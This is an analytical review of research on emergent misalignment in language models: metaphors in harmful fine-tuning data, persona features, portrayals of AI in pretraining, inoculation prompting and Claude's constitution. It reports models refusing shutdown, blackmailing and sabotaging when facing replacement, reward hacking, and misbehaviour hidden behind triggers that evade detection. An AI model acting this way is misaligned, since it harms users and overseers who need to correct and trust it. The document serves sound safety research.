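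Hu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-32B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, both reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned the models on harmful but innocent-looking advice about medicine or law, then tested them on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead a model to repeat common falsehoods. The Qwen3 base model graded the harmfulness of the responses on five levels, from "insignificant" to "critical". The misalignment rates below are the shares of responses graded "major" or "critical", the top two levels.

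### Poetry before harmful advice

In the first intervention, Hu and colleagues further pretrained both models on 42,700 ordinary poems, as a source of metaphors unrelated to the harmful advice. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the medical advice for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and the DeepSeek model on the legal advice for two. The comparison models received the same fine-tuning without the pretraining on poems.

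| Model | Test questions | Without poetry | With poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 23.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Medical | 24.4% | 33.8% |

Without poetry, Qwen3-32B's rate on security questions rose from 2.27% after one epoch of harmful advice to 24.5% after 10 and 47.1% after 20. The model trained on poetry reached 53.8% after 10 epochs, so the poems had a larger effect than doubling the harmful training.

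Hu and colleagues conclude from the TruthfulQA results that metaphors influence larger models more. The security results support this less clearly, because poetry multiplied the rate by about 2.2 in the larger model and 2.3 in the smaller one. The two models also differ in family, fine-tuning subject and number of epochs.

The main weakness is that the comparison models had no continued pretraining, so the poetry models had extra training as well as exposure to metaphors. Extra training can do harm by itself. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows that fine-tuning LLaMA-2 and Mistral on harmless maths, sentiment or code data made attacks on their safety training more likely to succeed. But in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), further harmless training left the models' misalignment about the same. A fair baseline would be models trained on the same amount of plain prose.

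Poetry may also have made the models worse at answering questions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on human-written web pages, and many outputs then read like web text instead of answers. They counted a response as misaligned only if a judge also found it coherent. Hu and colleagues' grader scored only harm, so it could have counted a confused answer about passwords as harmful. TruthfulQA has a similar problem, since a model that has lost knowledge will also state more falsehoods.

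### A worked example from the masked poems

Hu and colleagues partly addressed the baseline problem by training a third version of the DeepSeek model on the same poems with the metaphors masked.

| Test questions | No poetry | Masked poetry | Full poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 7.0% | 12.9% | 16.4% |
| Medical | 24.4% | 28.5% | 33.8% |

On security questions, full poetry raised the rate by 9.4 percentage points, from 7.0% to 16.4%. Masking the metaphors lowered it to 12.9%, removing 37% of the increase. On medical questions, full poetry also added 9.4 points, and masking removed 5.3 of them, or 56%.

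About half of the poetry effect therefore remained after masking. This could come from metaphors that the masking missed, other qualities of poetry, or the extra training. The part that disappeared is also hard to interpret, because masking any words in a poem leaves the model less to learn from, and Hu and colleagues report no version with random words masked. The differences are also small. If this test used 300 questions per subject, as the Qwen3-32B test did, 3.5 points is about 10 answers, which could be due to chance.

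### Metaphors masked in the harmful advice

Hu and colleagues did include a random-mask control. They used the Qwen3 base model to identify metaphors in about 19,000 harmful medical answers, and it marked 49,772. They then fine-tuned one copy of each model on answers with those metaphors masked, and another on answers with the same number of random tokens masked.

| Model | Test questions | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked | Difference in points |
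|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1% | 28.8% | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0% | 19.3% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 18.3% | 15.7% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 37.0% | 35.2% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Legal | 47.0% | 44.2% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 46.0% | 4.8 |

The drop on security questions for Qwen3-32B is the strongest result in the study. With 400 questions per condition, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about six points, and this drop is three times as large. The legal result is also larger than chance would usually produce. The other four results are not, though they all go in the expected direction. The six rows come from only two pairs of trained models, so they are not independent, and two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

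A smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, had a rate of 13.3% on legal questions with random masking and 10.7% with metaphors masked. Hu and colleagues read the smaller gap as further evidence that metaphors matter more in larger models. The effect could equally be specific to one large model or one training run.

Masking random tokens did not reduce misalignment as much, so masking alone cannot explain the full reduction. But the kinds of words masked might matter, whether or not they are metaphors. Metaphors are usually verbs, nouns and adjectives, while a random token is often "the", "of" or a comma. In the examples that Hu and colleagues gave their detector, the marked text is sometimes a whole phrase, such as "attacked my argument" or "drove home the point". Masking whole phrases can delete the harmful advice along with the metaphor. If the control masked only one token for each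 marked phrase, it also removed less text.

The detector is not accurate enough to settle the question. On a standard collection of annotated English, about half of the words it marked were not metaphorical (49% precision), and it missed more than half of the real metaphors (45% recall). Hu and colleagues correctly point out that missed metaphors should make the measured effect smaller, but the wrongly marked words are a greater concern. If the same precision applied to the medical answers, around 25,000 of the masked items were not metaphors. The other detectors they compared were worse, with a precision of 26% to 29%.

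A better control would mask literal verbs, nouns and adjectives of the same length. Replacing each metaphor with a literal paraphrase would be better still, because the bad advice would stay complete. Testing the models on new medical questions would also help. If metaphors spread misalignment from one subject to another, removing them should reduce it in security and law but not in medicine. If masking only weakens the training, misalignment should fall in medicine too.

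### Whether the grader can be trusted

The Qwen3 base model both found the metaphors and graded the responses, which creates another risk. A model trained without metaphors may write more plainly, and the grader could mistake plain writing for less harmful writing. The researchers checked the grader by rating 100 responses from each masking condition themselves.

| Responses rated major or critical | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked |
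|---|---|---|
| By the researchers | 66 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| By the Qwen3 grader | 54 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The gap is 29 points in the researchers' ratings and 12 in the grader's. The grader missed 13 severe responses in the random-mask sample and two in the metaphor-mask sample, where it was also more likely to rate mild responses as severe. These errors made the effect look smaller, so using one model for both jobs is less of a problem than it first appears. But vivid wording can sway people too, and an outside team that did not know the hypothesis would have been a better check.

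In the first version of the abstract, Hu and colleagues claimed a "strong causal relationship" between metaphors in training data and misalignment, which the current version softens to "strong evidence". Even that is too strong for models other than Qwen3-32B. The experiments do show that something about the marked words influences how far the effects of harmful training spread in that model.

### Metaphors and re-alignment

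Further training on good examples can undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and about 120 examples returned its misalignment score almost to zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though training on code had caused the misalignment.

Hu and colleagues tested whether this repair also depends on metaphors. They re-aligned a misaligned Qwen3-32B with a few good medical answers, masking either metaphors or random tokens. They then counted critical responses to 200 questions on other subjects.

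| Good examples | Critical responses, random tokens masked | Critical responses, metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 9.0% | 10.5% |

With 10 examples, masking the metaphors left 49 critical responses instead of 33, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was four responses with 50 examples and three with 100. The choice of the 10 examples could matter as much as the masking.

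Masking metaphors thus weakened the effects of both the harmful training and the repair. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that metaphors help any behaviour spread, good or bad. But masking could also have had this effect simply by removing the more informative words from each example.

Other work gives reasons for caution about re-alignment results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples and then to resist further bad training. The researchers later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. If answer length can have this effect, missing words might too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found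 that most sets of good examples worked, however they were related to the original bad data, which leaves little need for metaphors or any other specific link between the two.

Hu and colleagues also changed metaphors in good examples in the prompt, without retraining the model. One example told a reader who wanted visible abs in two weeks that fitness is a journey, not a sprint. They changed the journey to a voyage across the Pacific and the sprint to a harbour cruise, to suggest danger, and the share of critical answers rose from 20% to 40%. In another example, they replaced a description of pain as the body's "warning system" with the more concrete "dashboard check engine light", and the share fell from 40% to 20%.

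These changes keep the advice nearly the same, so they come closer to a test of framing than masking does. The evidence is thin, however, because the questions were only those that Qwen3-32B had always answered critically, and percentages of 20 and 40 could come from a sample as small as five. The new sentences are also odder than the old ones, such as describing a diet as a harbour cruise. Testing several odd but harmless rewordings would show whether danger affected the result.

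### Features that change, and a detector

Hu and colleagues looked for the effect inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into interpretable features. They compared Qwen3-32B before and after the harmful medical training and picked out seven features linked to misaligned behaviour. They call a feature "global" if it is linked to misalignment on several subjects, and "local" if it is linked to misalignment only in medicine. One global feature responds to text about evading detection or controls, which fits the "bypass" example, and a local one responds to extreme health regimens.

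Training with metaphors masked changed the global features less than training with random tokens masked, but it changed the local features as much or more. This is some evidence that the model still learned about medicine from the masked data, and against the idea that masking weakened the training overall. But the global features were chosen for their link to misalignment on other subjects. A model that is less misaligned on those subjects should show smaller changes in these features whatever made it less misaligned, so the smaller changes add little to the behavioural result.

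None of the seven features represents a metaphor or a source domain. To show that the model had learned a mapping, researchers would need to find, for instance, that one feature activates on literal obstacles, medical precautions and security controls, and that altering this feature changes the model's advice on all three.

Hu and colleagues also trained a detector on these features to predict whether a response would be misaligned before the model wrote it. The detector is a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a simple probe. They trained it on 100 questions and tested it on another 100, half of which led to misaligned responses. It was right 75% of the time with 10 features and 80% with 50, compared with 50% for guessing. The 50-feature version scored 94% on its training questions, which is a sign of overfitting. The detector might be useful as a warning, but its accuracy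 isn't evidence about the role of metaphors, because it would work equally well if they had no part in the misalignment.

### The persona account

Wang and colleagues have a different explanation. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, including villains, cheats and people who give bad advice as a joke, and a model has to represent them to predict what they will say. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more probable. A character who likes to cause harm makes the wrong answer more probable in every example, so training strengthens that character. That character also has views on money, power and humanity, which appear when a user asks about subjects outside the fine-tuning data.

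To test the idea, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o and used 44 test prompts to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked about 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased, and steered the model with the top 1,000. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other strongest features were related to sarcasm.

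The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the tests did not yet detect any misalignment. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers named a character, such as a "bad boy persona", in their written reasoning.

Those reasoning models are hard for the metaphor hypothesis to explain. They were trained with reinforcement learning, which gave them only a score for each answer and no harmful text to imitate, yet they became misaligned. Models trained on insecure code also became misaligned. Programmers use metaphors such as "injection" and "back door", but a coding answer has far fewer metaphors than a page of medical advice. Metaphors in the training examples therefore cannot be necessary for emergent misalignment, though they may still add to it.

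In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues objected that a change in a model's features is a result of training, not the cause of the misalignment. They also reported that they could not reproduce the persona feature's strong role outside OpenAI's models. Steering partly answers the first objection, because weakening the persona feature in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. Steering gives weaker evidence for their own feature for evading controls. Strengthening it made the original Qwen3 model more misaligned, but changing it did not significantly reduce misalignment in the misaligned model.

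As for the second objection, the persona account is not limited to GPT-4o, but it may not fit every model equally well. Vetter and colleagues found persona-like features in four open-weight models from three families, using the same collection of harmful advice as Hu and colleagues. Steering the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering random features almost never had such an effect. The results were weaker in Llama and Qwen models, and the Qwen model was Qwen2.5-7B, not the Qwen3-32B that Hu and colleagues used.

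Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model generated from the same pages did, at rates of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3. Either the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of model-written text seems to matter. This is consistent with the poetry result, because Hu and colleagues used poems to prepare a model for harmful advice, not to replace that advice. It also suggests that the form of training text deserves as much attention as its imagery.

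The persona account also has problems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code respond quite differently from base models asked to play toxic characters, and often give answers near the top of the scale whatever the question. That looks more like damage to the model's ability to play characters than a switch to a new character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that one feature of the normal assistant was weaker in misaligned models, and that strengthening it brought misalignment below 1%. Misalignment may therefore come as much from losing the helpful character as from taking on a harmful one.

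The persona account currently has better support, because several teams have found persona features and shown that steering them can either increase or reduce misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that similar directions recur in models fine-tuned separately. This is easier to explain if different datasets strengthen something the model already had than if each dataset spreads harm through its own metaphors.

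### A result that would separate the two accounts

Researchers could train models on two versions of the same harmful medical advice, one full of metaphors and one literal, matched for length and harmfulness and checked by independent readers. If the metaphor hypothesis is right, the literal version should cause less misalignment on other subjects, even when both versions strengthen the persona features equally. If the persona account is right, both versions should cause the same amount of misalignment on other subjects, as long as they suggest the same kind of speaker.

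The pattern across subjects would be even more informative. If the metaphor causes the spread, training on advice to "bypass" precautions should affect a model's answers most in subjects where people also talk of bypassing things, such as computer security, and least in subjects without that metaphor. If the model has instead learned to act as a malicious character, the spread should not depend on the metaphor. The subjects would have to be matched in other ways, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in more similar ways on training and test questions when the model already represents those questions similarly.

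Both accounts could be partly right. A model may infer from a vivid metaphor who is speaking, just as readers in the crime experiments inferred from "beast" or "virus" what an official probably believed. Researchers could check this by steering the persona features to the same level in models trained on the metaphorical and the literal advice. If that removed the difference between the models, the metaphors had worked by suggesting a character. Any difference that remained would come from some other effect of the metaphors.

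## Training experiments with stories about AI and names for behaviour

Some framings describe the model itself or what it is doing. Web text contains many stories and other accounts of how artificial intelligence behaves, and many of them describe machines that turn against people. A developer's training prompt can also present the same act as cheating or as part of the task. If a model applies such descriptions to itself, they could affect its behaviour on every subject, whereas a metaphor for crime mostly affects how it reasons about crime.

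### Passages behind an answer about shutdown

Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to connect what a model says about itself with its training text. An assistant model had refused consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), they searched for the training passages that most increased the likelihood of this answer.

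Retraining the model without each passage would take far too much computation, so the researchers estimated each passage's effect with influence functions. In the basic form, the influence of a passage *z* on an answer is ∇log *p*(answer) · (−*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)). Here *L*(*z*) is the model's prediction error on the passage, and *H* describes how the total training error curves around the finished model's weights. The part in brackets estimates how those weights would shift if the passage counted slightly more in training. Multiplying it by ∇log *p*(answer) estimates how much that shift would raise the answer's log probability.

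For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and is sorry that the crew cannot stay. The second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, and the third was an imagined quarrel between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

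The larger model apparently drew on the theme of wanting to go on living rather than on particular phrases. Only one of the three passages is about a machine, so a developer who deleted every story about AI would leave much of the theme in place. But the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the calculation used the pretrained model and covered only a fraction of the pretraining text. The calculation also estimates the effect of small changes near the finished model, so it could miss larger reorganisations during training. To test whether stories about AI affect behaviour, researchers have to alter the stories in the training data.

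### Pretraining on good and bad portrayals of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues compared models whose pretraining data was meant to differ only in its text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on roughly 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision, behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Other language models generated these documents as news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

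The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had produced documents about similar situations, averaging about 2,800 of each kind per question. They produced none for the other 1,503, so these test whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, and its last two columns cover only questions with matching documents. Post-training used about two million example conversations, followed by training on preferred answers.

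| Text about AI | Before post-training, matching documents | Before post-training, no matching documents | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |
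| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Good AI added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover and remained after post-training. The gap between 35% and 13% appeared without any system prompt calling the model an AI, although many of the questions imply that it is one. A prompt experiment could not have shown this, because the portrayal was only in the training text.

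The evidence that bad portrayals make a model worse is less consistent. When the researchers added them throughout pretraining, misaligned choices rose by only six points in situations the portrayals covered and not at all in others. After post-training, this model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to steer away from it. But adding a tenth as much of the same text at the very end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Timing evidently matters a great deal, though nobody has a good explanation of why.

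Position bias accounts for little of the gap between the filtered model's 31% and the 45% scored by the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on ordinary text did have the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position, which pulls any score toward the 50% expected from guessing. But for most prompt formats, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If position decided a fifth of the filtered model's answers, which is enough to produce a 60/40 split, its score would rise only to about 35%.

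A bigger problem is that the filter removed more than portrayals of AI. It deleted 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including texts on biology and military affairs and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". One deleted transcript was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. The comparison model also came from an earlier project, not a matched new run.

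### What the portrayals did not change

Positive portrayals of AI worked best when they were specific. Tice and colleagues also tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, including *Huckleberry Finn*, and stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The models may therefore have learned what an AI does when someone threatens to replace it, rather than a general idea that AI is good. The researchers say the difference may be mainly due to how similar the documents were to the test questions.

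Personality tests support the narrower reading. The models hardly differed on five broad traits, such as openness and agreeableness. Good portrayals lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference. Good portrayals also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained them on harmful examples. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points.

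Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models also only chose between two written actions, which is far from acting in a real system. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than AI that seeks power, so better post-training might have closed the gap between the models. OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose post-training data the researchers reused, made misaligned choices 15% of the time without a system prompt, close to the 13% for the model trained on good portrayals of AI. Ordinary training can therefore reach about as low a rate as training on stories about well-behaved AI.

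### Old names for birds

A model may also draw conclusions about itself from text that never mentions AI. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned on outdated names for birds and then answered questions on other subjects as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

A bird's old name refers to the same bird as its modern one, so the names are a framing and contain no information about railways, medicine or the date. To answer as it did, the model had to connect the names with the period when people used them and then apply that period to other subjects. Word association explains the first step easily but not the second, because questions about unrelated subjects contain no bird names.

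The persona account of emergent misalignment fits well, because each of these names is more probable if the writer is from the nineteenth century. A model could also give the same answers by treating the whole conversation as an old document, without changing how it represents itself. Under either explanation, fine-tuning only selected an outlook that the model had already learned in pretraining. The model had learned about the nineteenth century from a twenty-first-century perspective, unlike historical language models, which were never trained on text about modern AI.

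### The same exploit under another description

If a model infers from its training examples what kind of speaker it is, a developer could change that inference by describing the examples differently. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, such as by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to exploit flawed tests became broadly misaligned, but far less so when the training prompt described the exploit as acceptable.

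An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest assistant would exploit a test 1% of the time and a cheating character would do so 90% of the time. Each exploit in training is then 90 times as probable from the cheating character as from the honest assistant, so training pushes the model strongly toward the cheating character. Now suppose the prompt says that exploiting the test is fine. The honest assistant might then do it 80% of the time, since it would be following the prompt, and the cheating character 95%. The ratio falls to about 1.2, so the exploit barely pushes the model toward the cheating character.

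Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting, and two papers from October 2025 share that main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) propose a theory that does not involve characters, in which a fraction *k* of any change in behaviour trained under one prompt carries over to other prompts. Suppose a model exploits tests 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 85% of the time when the prompt asks for it, and *k* is one half. Training under the ordinary prompt could raise the rate there by up to 95 points. Training under the request could raise the rate by at most 15 points, of which 7.5 would carry over to the ordinary prompt.

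This theory predicts that a prompt which draws out the bad behaviour more strongly before training should better limit its spread afterwards. Researchers can test this easily, and Wichers and colleagues use it as a rule for choosing prompts. The theory also implies a drawback, since good behaviour learned under an unusual prompt would also carry over only partly.

Small differences in wording can matter. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code with differently worded prompts. Prompts that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of the emergent misalignment, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well, even though the code was equally insecure. It isn't obvious why, and the difference could come from how strongly each word draws out the behaviour rather than from its meaning.

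### Whether the description or the trigger matters

A less encouraging explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees something like the training prompt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes roughly this mechanism, in which inoculation moves the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the range of ordinary prompts. If so, inoculation would make the misbehaviour harder to detect without making the model any better. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers.

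In line with this worry, Tan and colleagues found that after inoculation, the system prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out misalignment in models trained on insecure code. That prompt does not permit anything bad. It may have this effect because it resembles the situation in which the model learned the behaviour, which would make resemblance more important than permission. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites related work by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, who found that a fixed training prompt can make both good and bad traits depend on that prompt. If any fixed prompt can do this, a fair test of the description needs a comparison with an equally distinctive prompt that doesn't indicate whether the act is acceptable.

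*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models under prompts that assigned a persona, such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor". It measured narrowness, which is higher when a behaviour stays with the persona the model had during training. For some models, it first reduced the distance between the persona and the model's default character by training the persona to answer 8,000 web texts as the default would.

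| Persona during training on reward hacking | Narrowness without the first step | Narrowness after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Playful Mentor | 18.5 points | −0.1 points |
| Competitor | 34.6 points | 2.0 points |

Narrowness fell in all nine conditions of the experiment, even though the persona prompt was present during training. A distinctive prompt alone therefore does not keep a behaviour contained. How the model interprets the prompt also matters, particularly whether it treats the persona as itself or as someone else. However, the first step involved extra training, which may have changed more than the distance between the two characters.

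To show that a description limits the spread of a behaviour, a study also has to show that the model learned the behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait on the training subject and on other subjects. On a probit scale, which stretches percentages near 0% and 100%, the points for different training settings fell close to a straight line, and Qwen and Llama models of different sizes shared that line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread mainly because the model had learned less. Fine-tuning only the later layers worked better because it lowered the line's slope for unsafe behaviour. A useful description would also have to reduce the spread by more than the line predicts.

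### Stories and reasons in Claude's training

Developers have begun to use these findings. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic reduced blackmail and sabotage in test scenarios where an AI faces replacement. They think Claude 4 models treated such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, with the scenario otherwise unchanged, so a different name was enough to weaken the character that post-training had built.

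The researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's intended character and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments with smaller Claude models, the benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

The fiction's success seems to contradict the poor results Tice and colleagues had with stories. Anthropic's models are much more capable than theirs, and its stories narrate a character's reasons and inner state, while long rewritten novels are mostly about other things. Either difference could explain why the results differ. The comparison models skipped the document stage, so the experiment does not show whether the gains came from the stories' admirable AIs or from training on more text. The researchers say they do not know what a story needs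 to work.

Another comparison shows more clearly what giving reasons adds. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant turns down an opportunity to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour in three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that discussed the ethics of the choice reduced the rate to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of conversations, and the result was similar when the sets were the same size. As with the exploited tests, what the model learned from an act depended on the explanation that came with it. Here the explanation was in the answer rather than the prompt, so the model also had more ethical reasoning to imitate.

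The model reached the same 3% after training on a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. Copying does not easily explain this, because the model had to apply the reasoning to its own situation.

### The constitution and the human case

Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in *Claude's Constitution*, a long document addressed mainly to the model. Fortune (2026) reported its publication in January 2026 and highlighted a section on Claude's nature, in which the company says it does not know whether Claude has some kind of consciousness. Anthropic says Claude also uses the document to generate synthetic training data, including conversations and rankings of possible answers.

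*Conversations with Claude*, a commentary, quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to explore what memory, continuity and experience mean for an entity like itself, "rather than assuming its own experiences must mirror what a human would feel". In metaphor theory, human life is the source domain here and the model the target, and Anthropic wants Claude to check whether the comparison holds before accepting what follows from it.

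Human ideas about identity and death can fit a language model badly. Someone who loses all memory of the past loses much of what made them the same person, and nobody can live as several people at once. But a developer can run many copies of one model at the same time, and a conversation may begin with no record of any other. A model that applies these human ideas to itself could conclude that the end of a conversation is a kind of death and that it has a reason to prevent it. The passages that Grosse and colleagues linked to the shutdown answer, which feature a lonely computer and a dying man, show that training text can supply this way of thinking.

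A model would not have a neutral view of itself just because its developer left the subject alone. Anthropic writes that once it has decided to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action". The blackmail experiments support this, since Anthropic attributes the failures to models without suitable training falling back on fiction. If a model's sense of itself affects its judgement under pressure, as Anthropic believes, ignoring it also leaves a safety problem to chance.

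The objection is that Anthropic has replaced one supplied framing with another. Calling Claude "a new kind of entity" stresses how it differs from people and earlier software, while another writer might stress that it is a product. Lawfare compares the document to a screenwriter's "character bible", an account of who someone is supposed to be. The output of a model trained on such a document, and on further text written from it, may present a repeated conclusion as one the model has thought through. Anthropic also acknowledges a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it encourages.

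The company does not consistently avoid the human case either. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default and thinks some human qualities are worth encouraging. The fictional stories rely on the human case more heavily. Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of them to show good "mental health". The characters set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration emphasises how they ought to experience the situation. By writing such stories, the researchers tell the model what to feel, in terms taken from human psychology, which is hard to reconcile with asking it to find out for itself.

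These points are strong against any claim that the constitution frees Claude from framings, but they are a weaker reason to drop the passage. Every alternative also supplies a framing, and this passage at least says that the human picture of memory may be wrong. A model needs a second picture of memory to evaluate the first, and it can then compare both with the facts of its situation.

Claude's agreement with the passage is poor evidence that it makes this comparison. According to a third-party digest also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's models consistently endorse the "novel entity framing" when asked about the document. Models trained on the document would probably endorse it whether or not they had considered it. Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap between what models report as Claude's beliefs and what they report as their own, which persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.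 A model can learn a framing without fully adopting it, just as the participants could say what an official who called crime a beast would want without wanting it themselves.

Researchers could test whether a model thinks afresh about its own situation by changing the facts and the wording separately. They could tell the model that it does or does not keep records between conversations, and ask in each case what it would lose if a conversation ended. They could also ask the same question in words normally used for human death or for closing a computer file. A model that reasons about its own situation should change its answer when the facts change, but not when only the wording does. If it gives the constitution's answer every time, or follows the question's wording, it is relying on a framing that someone else provided.

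## Models trained only on historical text

The experiments described so far changed only part of a model's training text, so most modern concepts remained. Historical language models, which their builders often call "vintage" models, start from random weights and learn only from text written before a chosen date.

Models trained only on historical text are the most direct test of whether training text shapes how a model reasons, because the cutoff date determines which concepts the model can learn. No text from before 1900 explains the curvature of spacetime or the structure of DNA, so a model with that cutoff has to approach both with older concepts. With a modern model, researchers cannot be sure that a problem was absent from the training text.

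Telling a modern model to answer from an earlier date is a poor substitute for training one only on historical text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that this instruction does not reliably remove the model's later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model playing a banker in 1913 might use its knowledge of the coming war to advise against Austrian bonds, even if it never mentions the war. The model fine-tuned on old names for birds has the same limitation.

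### talkie and its web-trained twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compare a historical model with a modern one of the same design. Their historical model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works that old are out of copyright in the United States. When they released talkie in April 2026, it was the largest historical model that they knew of.

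They trained the twin with the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Some of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects account for the rest.

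They also measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. For a description of *n* bytes, the surprisal in bits per byte is −(1/*n*) Σ log₂ *p*(*w*ₜ), where the sum runs over its tokens. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, which shows that the cutoff affected what the model had learned. The rise was sharpest for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and surprisal then levelled off.

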